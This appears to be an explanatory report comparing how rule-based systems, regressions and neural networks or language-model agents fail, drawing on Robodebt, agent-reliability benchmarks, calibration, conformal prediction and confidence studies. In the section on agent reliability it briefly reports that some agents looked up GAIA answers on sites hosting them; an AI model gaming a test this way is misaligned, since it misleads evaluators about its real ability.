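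Unemployment benefits exist partly for people like her, who work for part of the year and claim benefits for the rest. Her annual income is the same as that of someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so no check on the annual figure could distinguish them. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, whose author wrote an expert report on the scheme, adds that averaging is particularly unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide.

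The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry with wide legal powers, reported in July 2023 that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Broker Daily's *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected over $750 million from 381,000 of them.

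Anyone who read the rule could have predicted these errors before the first letter went out, because the rule was accurate for people with steady earnings and unreliable for everyone else. An official could have found the risky files by looking for people who had claimed benefits for only part of a year. If a neural network had produced the same debts, an auditor might have had to collect many wrong ones before finding what they had in common.

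The people who received the letters also knew when they had worked, while the Dutch benefits officials had no comparable knowledge. But a payslip is stronger proof than memory, and the scheme covered debts as far back as the financial year 2010–11, so someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from five years earlier.

Complaints still came early. In *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt*, Wilkie (2023), a member of parliament, says that he raised the alarm in 2016 after hearing from distressed constituents. He spoke publicly and went to ministers and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies. This suggests that people first noticed the problem through its effects and not by studying the rule. Knowing the rule made it possible to show that the complaints were not isolated mistakes, because one woman's payslips were enough to prove that the method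 would fail for anyone with a similar year of earnings.

Some officials knew about the problem without the complaints. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* (2023) reports that, according to the Commission, people knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and legal advice, and The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports that the Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the illegality. Outside bodies did not make up for this, and the report also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, according to the law blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

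The government had introduced the scheme as a budget measure, so stopping it would have meant giving up money it expected to recover. It ended the scheme in November 2019, the year the Federal Court ruled it unlawful, and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. For at least three years before that, people outside the government could see that the debts were wrong, but they could not stop the letters.

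## Whether neural networks and language models fail on standard inputs

Anyone who read Robodebt's rule could tell that it would fail people with uneven earnings, but nobody can list the cases in which a large neural network will fail. People who think AI is different also say that networks fail even on standard inputs, but it isn't obvious what "standard" means for a system whose inputs are photographs or free text.

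People use the word "standard" in at least three ways. A statistician may mean that a case comes from the *training distribution*, which is to say that the same process produced it and the training examples. If a hospital sets aside a random tenth of its scans and trains a network on the rest, the scans it set aside are standard in this sense. An analyst looking at a graph may mean that a case lies between the recorded cases, as a flat of 90 square metres lies between flats of 40 and 150. A user means that a case looks routine to her.

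An input can be standard in one of these senses but not another. If a network learns from a random sample of road scenes, a photograph of an overturned lorry may come from the training distribution, but no driver would call the scene routine. Images from a hospital's new scanner can look routine to staff but fall outside the training distribution. Most users of a language model can't check whether an input comes from the training distribution, because they have never seen the training text.

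### Almost every new image lies outside the old ones

The usual exact definition of "between the recorded cases" is inside their *convex hull*. With one input, the hull is the range from the smallest recorded value to the largest. With two, it is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all the points on a graph. In general, a case lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of recorded cases, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Prediction is called interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it.

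This works well for flats but badly for photographs. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 recorded cases and the inputs vary independently of one another. On any one input, a new case is as likely as each of the others to have the smallest or the largest value, so it falls within the recorded range with probability

1 − 2/1,001 = 999/1,001.

If a case has about a 99.8 percent chance of falling within the range on each input, independently of the others, the chance that it falls within the range on all of 12 inputs is about 98 percent. For the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit, the chance is about 21 percent. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, it is practically zero. The chance of being in the hull is lower still, because a case has to be within every range to be in the hull, and often that isn't enough.

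Pixels in real photographs are not independent, so this calculation is only a guide. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, tested real images. They also considered the objection that the test should use features instead of pixels, because a trained network turns an image into a shorter list of features before it chooses a label. Using a network that produces 512 features per image, they picked some of these features at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

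| Features used | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR) | Large photographs (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

The ImageNet column is based on a million training images. More data would help very little, because the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points scattered evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number is roughly 2^(d/2) / d when d is large. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion.

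Classifiers still label many of these test images correctly. Nearly all images fall outside the hull, whether a network labels them correctly or not, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate how well a model will perform.

A case can be outside the hull and still be close to the data. If the recorded cases are spaced around a circle, any new point on the circle is outside their hull, even if it almost touches one of them, because the straight lines joining neighbouring points run inside the circle. Something similar happens when each case has many inputs, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape is close to its surface. The outer 1 percent of a ball's radius holds 3 percent of its volume in three dimensions and 99.96 percent in 784. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives this as the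 reason a model must extrapolate even when new cases come from the training distribution. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found every test image outside the hull, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

The test fails completely when each case has more inputs than there are recorded cases. For example, three flats, each described by ten facts, form a triangle with no thickness, and a fourth flat has practically no chance of lying exactly on it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" here.

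A linear classifier that reads the same pixels as a neural network also extrapolates on almost every image. To say that a system fails mainly on outliers, one needs a measure of how far a case is from the data, such as leverage in regression. Researchers have proposed many such measures for neural networks, but none is as well established.

### Far from the examples, or close to them

Marcus attributes the failures of neural networks to the distance between an input and the training data. One of his examples is a car crash involving an overturned double trailer. He quotes Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who explains that the car's system had not been trained on pictures of a trailer in that position. A person would have seen that something big was in the road.

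Marcus also gives the example of multiplication. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers but about 8 × 10^19 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so no training text can contain more than a tiny share of the longer problems. A calculator applies one procedure to all of them. Marcus concludes that neural networks have always handled outliers badly, while systems built from explicit rules have always handled them well.

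That is the opposite of the claim that older systems fail mainly on outliers, and it is too strong as a general statement about rules. MYCIN gave dangerous advice on cholera, a disease outside its field. A calculator handles unfamiliar numbers because its rules cover every number, but MYCIN's rules did not cover every patient. In the policy report *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) likewise says that rule-based systems can guarantee correct results within a narrow domain, but that their performance collapses outside it.

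If Marcus is right about networks, their users have a warning sign, because they can see that a multiplication is long or that a road is blocked. Errors should become more common as cases become more unusual and almost disappear on routine ones. The opposing view, that AI fails unpredictably on standard inputs, implies that errors persist on routine cases and that a user's sense of what is unusual does little to help her find them.

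Frequent failures would not by themselves refute Marcus, because unusual cases can be common together even if each kind is rare. As one reader commented under his essay, "long tail" may be a better term than "outliers". If a car could meet 10,000 odd situations, each on one trip in 100,000, it would meet at least one on almost 10 percent of its trips.

A harder problem for Marcus is that people can call almost any failure an outlier afterwards. He counts subtly altered word problems as unusual circumstances, and he expects trouble whenever a case only superficially resembles the training examples. But an altered word problem looks ordinary to users. If they can learn that it was an outlier only by seeing the system fail, his explanation may be true but doesn't help them predict the failure.

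Researchers can get around the lack of an agreed measure by giving a system the same task several times. The task is equally far from the training examples each time, so distance can't explain why the system succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. (It may still explain why the system succeeds four times out of five instead of always.)

### What older tests found

Some early evidence that neural networks fail on ordinary-looking inputs came from image classifiers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 unaltered photographs, of which a widely used type of classifier labeled only about 2 percent correctly. They chose photographs that another network had misclassified, so the collection shows that such images exist but not that they are common.

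D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy differed more on other images, such as eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. By contrast, two analysts who fit a regression to the same data and inputs usually get the same equation. The network results partly fit Marcus's view, because the differences were larger outside the training distribution, but a clinician might well have considered the new camera's scans routine.

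*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) compared successive models from several families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The models did better on questions that people found easier, but no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to count on having no errors. The newer models also gave wrong answers to questions that earlier ones had tended to avoid.

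Carchidi describes a 2025 study by Vendrow and colleagues, who returned to old tests that the field regarded as solved. They removed ambiguous questions so that a perfect score was possible, and almost every model still made simple mistakes on almost every test. Some mistakes followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small got more than 85 percent of the problems wrong, mostly by choosing the first event. When a number was already whole, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still rounded it up 20 percent of the time, particularly if the number was near a prime.

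Asking which event came second is routine, so these errors are evidence against the idea that language models fail only on unusual cases. The errors also followed a pattern, and once the researchers had found it, anyone could predict that the three models would probably get the next such question wrong. Testing can therefore make failures on standard inputs predictable without removing them.

Other errors that Carchidi reports are harder to anticipate. Testers often show a model a few worked examples before the question, and in an October 2025 study the researchers changed only the character separating the examples. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on a test of common sense fell by 40 percent when they replaced "!" with "?", a change that no user would think made a case unusual. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o's best and worst scores differed by 45.6 percent.

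Carchidi also gives evidence that supports Marcus. In the puzzle Blocksworld, a model has to plan how to stack blocks in a given order. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 37.3 percent of an altered and randomised version, and 23.6 percent of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps. A rule-based planning program solved all of them. When a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. In both cases, an observer could have identified the risky conditions beforehand by counting the steps or noticing the dark traffic lights.

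Carchidi concludes that language models "fail in arbitrary circumstances", but his evidence on Blocksworld doesn't support so strong a claim. He is arguing for $1.5 billion of public investment in systems that combine neural networks with rules. Most of the models in the tests he cites date from 2024 or earlier, and models have since become much more accurate, so the question is what has happened to the remaining errors.

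### Fifteen agents, five attempts each

More recently, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could take actions with tools such as a web browser or a database instead of only writing an answer.

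Rabanser and colleagues used two collections of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent has to change bookings or issue refunds according to the airline's policy. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

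Companies sell agents to do these kinds of work, and a traveller would consider cancelling a flight a routine request. But GAIA's three levels range from simple look-ups to problems that need several tools, and every agent did worse on the harder levels. A user can therefore still improve her chances by being more careful with complicated requests.

Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data, for example by writing a time as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00". After each task, they asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They calculated twelve measures: four of consistency, three of robustness to changed conditions, three of predictability, and two of how often and how badly an agent broke rules.

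The measure of most interest here is *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

Five successes or five failures give a score of 1. Four successes and one failure give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and a split of three to two gives 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

The February 2026 preprint used a formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, and its scores ran from 30 to 75 percent. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the mistake and publishes corrected figures, so part of the rise in scores since February comes from the corrected formula rather than better agents. The team also found that agents could sometimes find GAIA's answers. Some agents went straight to websites that host the answers, and the team has since blocked common ones.

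| | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87, partly because an agent that nearly always succeeds has few chances to be inconsistent. But even the most accurate agent succeeds on some attempts at a task and fails on others. With five attempts per task, a score of 0.85 means that results were mixed on between 16 percent of tasks, if they all split three-two, and 23 percent, if they all split four-one.

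The score is not enough to determine what share of the agent's failures came from those tasks. If the agent failed them only once in five attempts, they account for about a quarter of its failures, and the rest came from tasks it failed every time. If it usually failed them, they account for nearly all of its failures. The share matters for detection because a tester can list the tasks an agent always fails but cannot predict which attempt will fail on a task it only sometimes fails.

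An agent can also score high on consistency while failing most tasks, because failing every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7 percent of tasks and has a consistency score of 0.80. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a page of results for one older model, gives 20.5 percent accuracy on τ-bench and a consistency of 0.76.

Rewording the instructions noticeably reduced the agents' accuracy. Robustness to rewording is an agent's accuracy with reworded instructions divided by its accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1. The lowest score was 0.76, which means that agent lost about a quarter of its successes. Only two of the 15 agents kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy when the wording changed, compared with 12 when tools failed.

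If unfamiliar circumstances were the main cause of failure, a tool that stops responding should do more damage than a customer who says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Marcus could reply that the developers may have trained their models on many tool failures and few of these rewordings. Nobody outside the companies can check this without access to the training data. Either way, an ordinary rewording gives the user no reason to be suspicious.

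Rabanser and colleagues tested one set-up for each collection of tasks, and other set-ups might give different results. τ-bench is also small, so a single task accounts for almost 4 percentage points of an agent's accuracy. The agents rated their own confidence. Another language model judged which rules they had broken, and it can make mistakes, so the measures of rule-breaking may be wrong in places.

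### Different answers to the same question

A fitted regression always gives the same output for the same inputs, as did MYCIN. If a bank's model wrongly scores an applicant at 580, it will score her at 580 again tomorrow given the same inputs, so an auditor can reproduce the error. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an agent can lack this consistency, such as one that approves a customer's refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, although the policy and the request are identical.

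Language models' results vary partly because developers often have them pick each fragment of text at random, in proportion to its probability, to make the writing more varied. Developers can turn this off so that the model always picks the likeliest fragment. Rabanser and colleagues did so for every model that allowed it, but the results still varied.

Some of the remaining variation comes from rounding. In the arithmetic that most computers use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many people's requests together may add the same numbers in a different order from one moment to the next. If two fragments are almost tied, such a tiny difference can change which one comes out on top. Everything the model writes next depends on that choice, so two attempts that begin alike can end with different actions. (In GAIA, web pages can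 also change between attempts.)

A regression also rounds its numbers, but the rounding affects only the sixteenth digit. It could change a decision only for an applicant whose score was almost exactly at the bank's threshold.

Agents are particularly likely to fail on standard inputs because they take many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes the task only 82 percent of the time, and different attempts fail at different steps. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action on each attempt but varied the order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to approach a task.

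This variation makes testing less informative. An analyst who checks a regression's output for one set of inputs doesn't need to check it again unless someone refits the model or the world changes. But suppose an agent handles a particular refund request correctly on 80 percent of attempts. A manager who tries the request once will probably see the agent succeed and may conclude that it can do the job. If she tries it five times, she still has a 33 percent chance of seeing no failure. To be 95 percent confident that the agent fails on this request less than 1 percent of the time, she would need about 300 successes in a row.

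Not all AI varies in this way. An image classifier with fixed weights returns the same label for the same image, apart from rounding, and engineers can make a language model repeatable if they control the hardware and the order of its calculations. The comparison with regression therefore depends partly on how a company runs its system. Repeatable errors can also do more harm. Robodebt made the same mistake for everyone with the same pattern of earnings, which made the fault easier to prove but multiplied the number of false debts.

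### Rare errors and unpredictable errors

Rabanser and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while their overall measure of reliability, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

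How large this gap looks depends on the scale. Across the 15 agents, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87, which seems small next to accuracies from 16.7 to 80.0 percent. But the shortfall from a perfect reliability score falls from 0.31 to 0.13, or by more than half. In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that progress in reliability need not be slow just because it is slower than progress in accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They do not expect this, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 percent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

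They also consider the objection that nobody will care about unpredictable errors once errors are rare enough. They accept this in principle, but put the threshold at 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy for agents that act alone where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would make ten mistakes a day at the lower figure and one every ten days at the higher.

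A lower error rate means fewer failures, but it doesn't make the remaining ones easier to find. Suppose an older system sorts 1,000 letters a day and gets 100 wrong, 80 of them among the 100 handwritten letters. A clerk who has time to check 100 letters checks the handwritten ones, corrects 80 errors and misses 20. The office then switches to a language model that makes only 20 errors a day, scattered at random. The clerk again checks 100 letters, but finds about two errors and misses about 18.

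The new system makes a fifth as many errors, but almost as many get past the clerk as before. If nobody had been checking, uncorrected errors would have fallen from 100 to 20. If the language model made only two errors a day, it would be the better choice with or without a clerk. Unpredictability does the most harm when a system is accurate enough to replace one whose errors people knew how to find, but still makes enough errors to need checking.

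Rare errors are also harder to study. A tester who wants to collect 20 errors and look for a pattern, like the one in questions about which event came second, needs about 100 cases at an error rate of 20 percent and about 20,000 at 0.1 percent. Users may therefore know less about where a system fails as it becomes more accurate, unless its developers test it much more.

The agents' confidence could help detect failures if it were lower on the tasks they failed. The table reports two measures of confidence. Calibration compares an agent's stated confidence with its success rate, and it has improved markedly in recent models. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. It is the same area under the curve used in the sepsis studies, where 0.5 is no better than chance. An agent that solves 80 of 100 tasks and states 80 percent confidence on every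 task is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is 0.5.

The most accurate of the 15 agents comes close to this. Its calibration is 0.80 and its discrimination is 0.54, so its confidence gives a user a fair idea of how often it fails but almost no idea when. On GAIA, discrimination has hardly improved across generations of models, and it has worsened in some of the newest.

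## Whether a system can warn that an output is wrong

The most accurate agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested gave a fair idea of how often it failed, but almost no indication of which tasks it had failed. Some other warning methods use numbers from inside a neural network, while others need only a record of past outputs and work for any system.

### How a network's confidence score arises

The last layer of an image classifier gives each possible label a number called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Suppose a network that reads chest scans gives "tumour" a logit of 4, "pneumonia" 1 and "healthy" 0. Raising e to these powers gives 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The network's confidence in "tumour" is therefore 54.6 / 58.3, or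 about 94 percent.

A wrong answer can get a high score because softmax only compares the available labels with each other. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives "cat" a logit of 4 and "dog" a logit of 1, its confidence in "cat" is 95 percent. Logits of −6 and −9 give the same confidence, because only the difference between them matters. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a classifier may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs.

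Logistic regression has the same weakness. It turns log-odds into a probability with the two-label form of softmax, so a bank's regression can also give a probability near 0 or 1 for an applicant unlike any in its data.

Training can also make a network overconfident. The usual procedure penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right label. The penalty falls from 0.105 to 0.010 as p rises from 90 to 99 percent. A network that already labels every training image correctly can therefore keep reducing its penalty by making its logits larger, which also tends to make it more confident when it mislabels a new image. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that networks' confidence had become less accurate even as their labels improved.

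### Measuring and correcting calibration

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence p, a share p of the outputs with that confidence is right. The most common measure of the shortfall is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. Suppose a network is 95 percent confident about 600 scans and gets 540 right, and 70 percent confident about another 400 and gets 240 right. The gaps are 5 and 10 percentage points, so the error is

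0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

The result depends on how the analyst draws the bins.

A simple remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T. Engineers choose the T that brings confidence closest to accuracy on a separate set of labelled images. With T = 2, the logits for the chest scan become 2, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in "tumour" falls from 94 to 74 percent. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the improvement in calibration as dramatic.

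Temperature scaling never changes which label a network ranks highest, so it doesn't correct any wrong labels. With two labels, it also keeps the scans in the same order of confidence, so a doctor who checks the 50 least certain scans will check the same 50 as before.

Even a perfectly calibrated system makes confident errors. Among 10,000 outputs with 99 percent confidence, about 100 are wrong, and they have the same confidence score as the correct ones. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such errors in classifiers. The researchers calibrated the classifiers first so that the search would find systematic mistakes and not just the effects of poor calibration.

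### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also try to detect inputs that come from a different source than the training data. One method takes the features that a network computes just before it chooses a label and measures how far they are from those of the training images. The measure is often Mahalanobis distance, which also flagged the large flat with two rooms. Another method treats low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

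Li and colleagues argue that neither method addresses the right question. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from familiar images with an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than chance.

In networks trained on a large collection of photographs, keeping only the features that best separated familiar images from a particular unfamiliar collection improved detection of the unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one collection could make detection worse on another, so engineers would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

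Regression has a milder form of this problem. An analyst can measure how unusual a flat's area and number of rooms are, but if the data include nothing else, she will not notice that the property is a houseboat.

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still miss errors on familiar ones. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, 100 of them from an unfamiliar scanner, and its network labels 95 percent of the familiar scans correctly. The detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar scans and pass the other 9,900, including 495 with wrong labels.

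Low confidence can reveal some wrong labels on familiar scans, because a familiar scan may be blurred or ambiguous. Li and colleagues count a warning on such a scan as a mistake because the scan is familiar, but the warning may be useful to a doctor who wants to know whether the label is right.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a system's past errors to attach a range to its next output. Suppose an estate agency has a program that predicts the prices of flats, and the agency wants a range that contains the true price 90 percent of the time.

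1. The agency sets aside 99 past sales that nobody used to build the program.
2. For each sale, it calculates a score, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual price.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its cut-off. Say this is 30,000 euros.
4. For each new flat, it reports the predicted price plus or minus 30,000 euros.

This works because, if the new flat comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order. The range contains the true price if the new score takes one of the first 90 places, which has a 90 in 100 chance. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the general rule. With n scores and a target error of α, the score to use is the one in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

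The argument requires only that the 100 cases be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order was equally likely. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the argument doesn't require the model to be correct, whereas the classical prediction interval relies on the equation having the right form. The agency could use a neural network, a regression or a list of rules, and the range would still contain the true value 90 percent of the time, though a worse program would have a wider range.

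The method also works for labels. The score can be 1 minus the network's confidence in the right label. If the cut-off is 0.85, the hospital reports every label with a confidence of at least 15 percent. For the chest scan after temperature scaling, the confidences are 74, 16 and 10 percent, so the doctor sees "tumour or pneumonia" and knows that the output is uncertain.

Builders can offer the same guarantee, with the same limits, for every type of system. People who think undetected failure is a shared problem can cite this as evidence.

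The main limit is that 90 percent is an average over all cases. Suppose that one flat in ten is above a shop, and that the range contains the true price for 45 percent of these flats and 95 percent of the others. The overall figure is

0.10 × 45% + 0.90 × 95% = 90%.

The agency's claim is accurate, but a buyer of a flat above a shop gets a range that is wrong more often than right.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that people often want a guarantee for a given individual, but that no method can provide an exact one without assumptions about the source of the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reports that when the inputs vary continuously, a method designed to give such a guarantee without those assumptions produces trivial ranges, such as a price range that includes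 every possible price.

If the agency suspects a problem with flats above shops, it can run the procedure on them separately. It needs at least nine past sales of such flats for a 90 percent range. With eight, the rule gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9. The rule then requires a ninth score, but there are only eight, so the range has no limit.

The type of system matters because someone has to know which group to check for errors. An analyst who plots a regression's residuals may notice that they are large for flats above shops. An engineer can make the same comparison for a network that reads photographs of flats, but only for groups she can name, and the network may do badly on pictures with a feature that nobody has a name for.

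### What a clean test record shows

Testers can also find an upper bound on any system's failure rate without knowing how it works. If the system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5 percent. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 independent tests can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use.

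Like any overall error rate, this figure does not show which applicants the system still fails on. A system that failed only on applicants with one rare combination of circumstances would be as likely to pass all 3,000 tests as one that failed on random applicants at the same rate.

Developers often fix the failures that testing reveals, so they may care more about the kinds they have not yet seen. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a way to bound the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. They build on the Good–Turing estimate, which people have used to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals seen. If 1,000 sessions with an AI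 agent reveal 80 kinds of failure that occurred only once, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is about 8 percent.

A developer who checks such an estimate after every session, and stops as soon as it looks good, will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. The researchers avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. In a simplified version, a gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below 10 percent. Each session without one multiplies her money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If the true chance is 10 percent or more, the odds are never in her favour, and she has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The developer can therefore stop testing when she does. That takes 62 sessions if no new kind of failure appears, and each new kind sets her back about 12 sessions. (The full method averages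 over many sizes of bet and many starting points.)

The paper tests this on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. A language model looked for concrete failures in 1,033 sessions with low success scores, and the researchers grouped the failures it described into 538 kinds. They then drew sessions at random from nearly all of the 5,001. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10 percent.

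These agents failed in so many ways that a developer could watch thousands of sessions and still expect new kinds of failure, which supports the view that AI's failures are hard to anticipate. But the number of kinds depends on how finely someone divides them, and a coarser grouping would have let testing stop sooner. Related methods also already exist for finding bugs in ordinary software. The researchers acknowledge that their bound ignores how much harm a failure does, so a rare disaster counts the same as a rare typing error.

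### Repeated answers

A language model's inconsistency can itself be a warning. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that measures *semantic entropy*. It puts the same question to a model several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If a share pᵢ of the answers has meaning i, the entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

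The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

MYCIN and a fitted regression would each give the same answer however often someone asked the same question, so users could not spot an error from inconsistent answers. A language model's answers can vary, which makes the model hard to test but also gives its users a warning sign that users of older systems lack.

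But a model can also repeat the same mistake. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these mistakes self-consistent errors and reports that all four types of detection method it tested performed poorly on them. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but at least as many self-consistent ones. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors, 20 of them self-consistent, and a larger one makes 40, again with 20 self-consistent. The larger model makes fewer errors, but repeating the question cannot reveal half of them, compared with a fifth of the small model's.

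Different models often repeat different mistakes, so the paper proposes adding signals from inside a second model. This improved error detection considerably in three families of models.

### Stated confidence and abstention

Asking a model how sure it is takes only one attempt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by giving 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability that it was right.

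The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right answer stated with 90 percent confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong answer stated with the same confidence scores 0.81. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

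Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always says 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.25, worse than the random guesser. Doing worse than the guesser is therefore not proof of poor calibration. No perfectly calibrated model can be expected to score above 0.25, however, so Flash-Lite's confidence must have been misleading.

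Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it reported higher confidence, so its confidence helped show which answers to check. It did this much better than Rabanser's most accurate agent, whose confidence distinguished successes from failures at close to chance, but the tasks were different. A model may be better at judging one short answer than a long series of actions, any of which could have gone wrong.

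*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Across the four models it tested, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for a confidence measure that the researchers had calibrated themselves. Both measures helped predict when a model would decline to answer.

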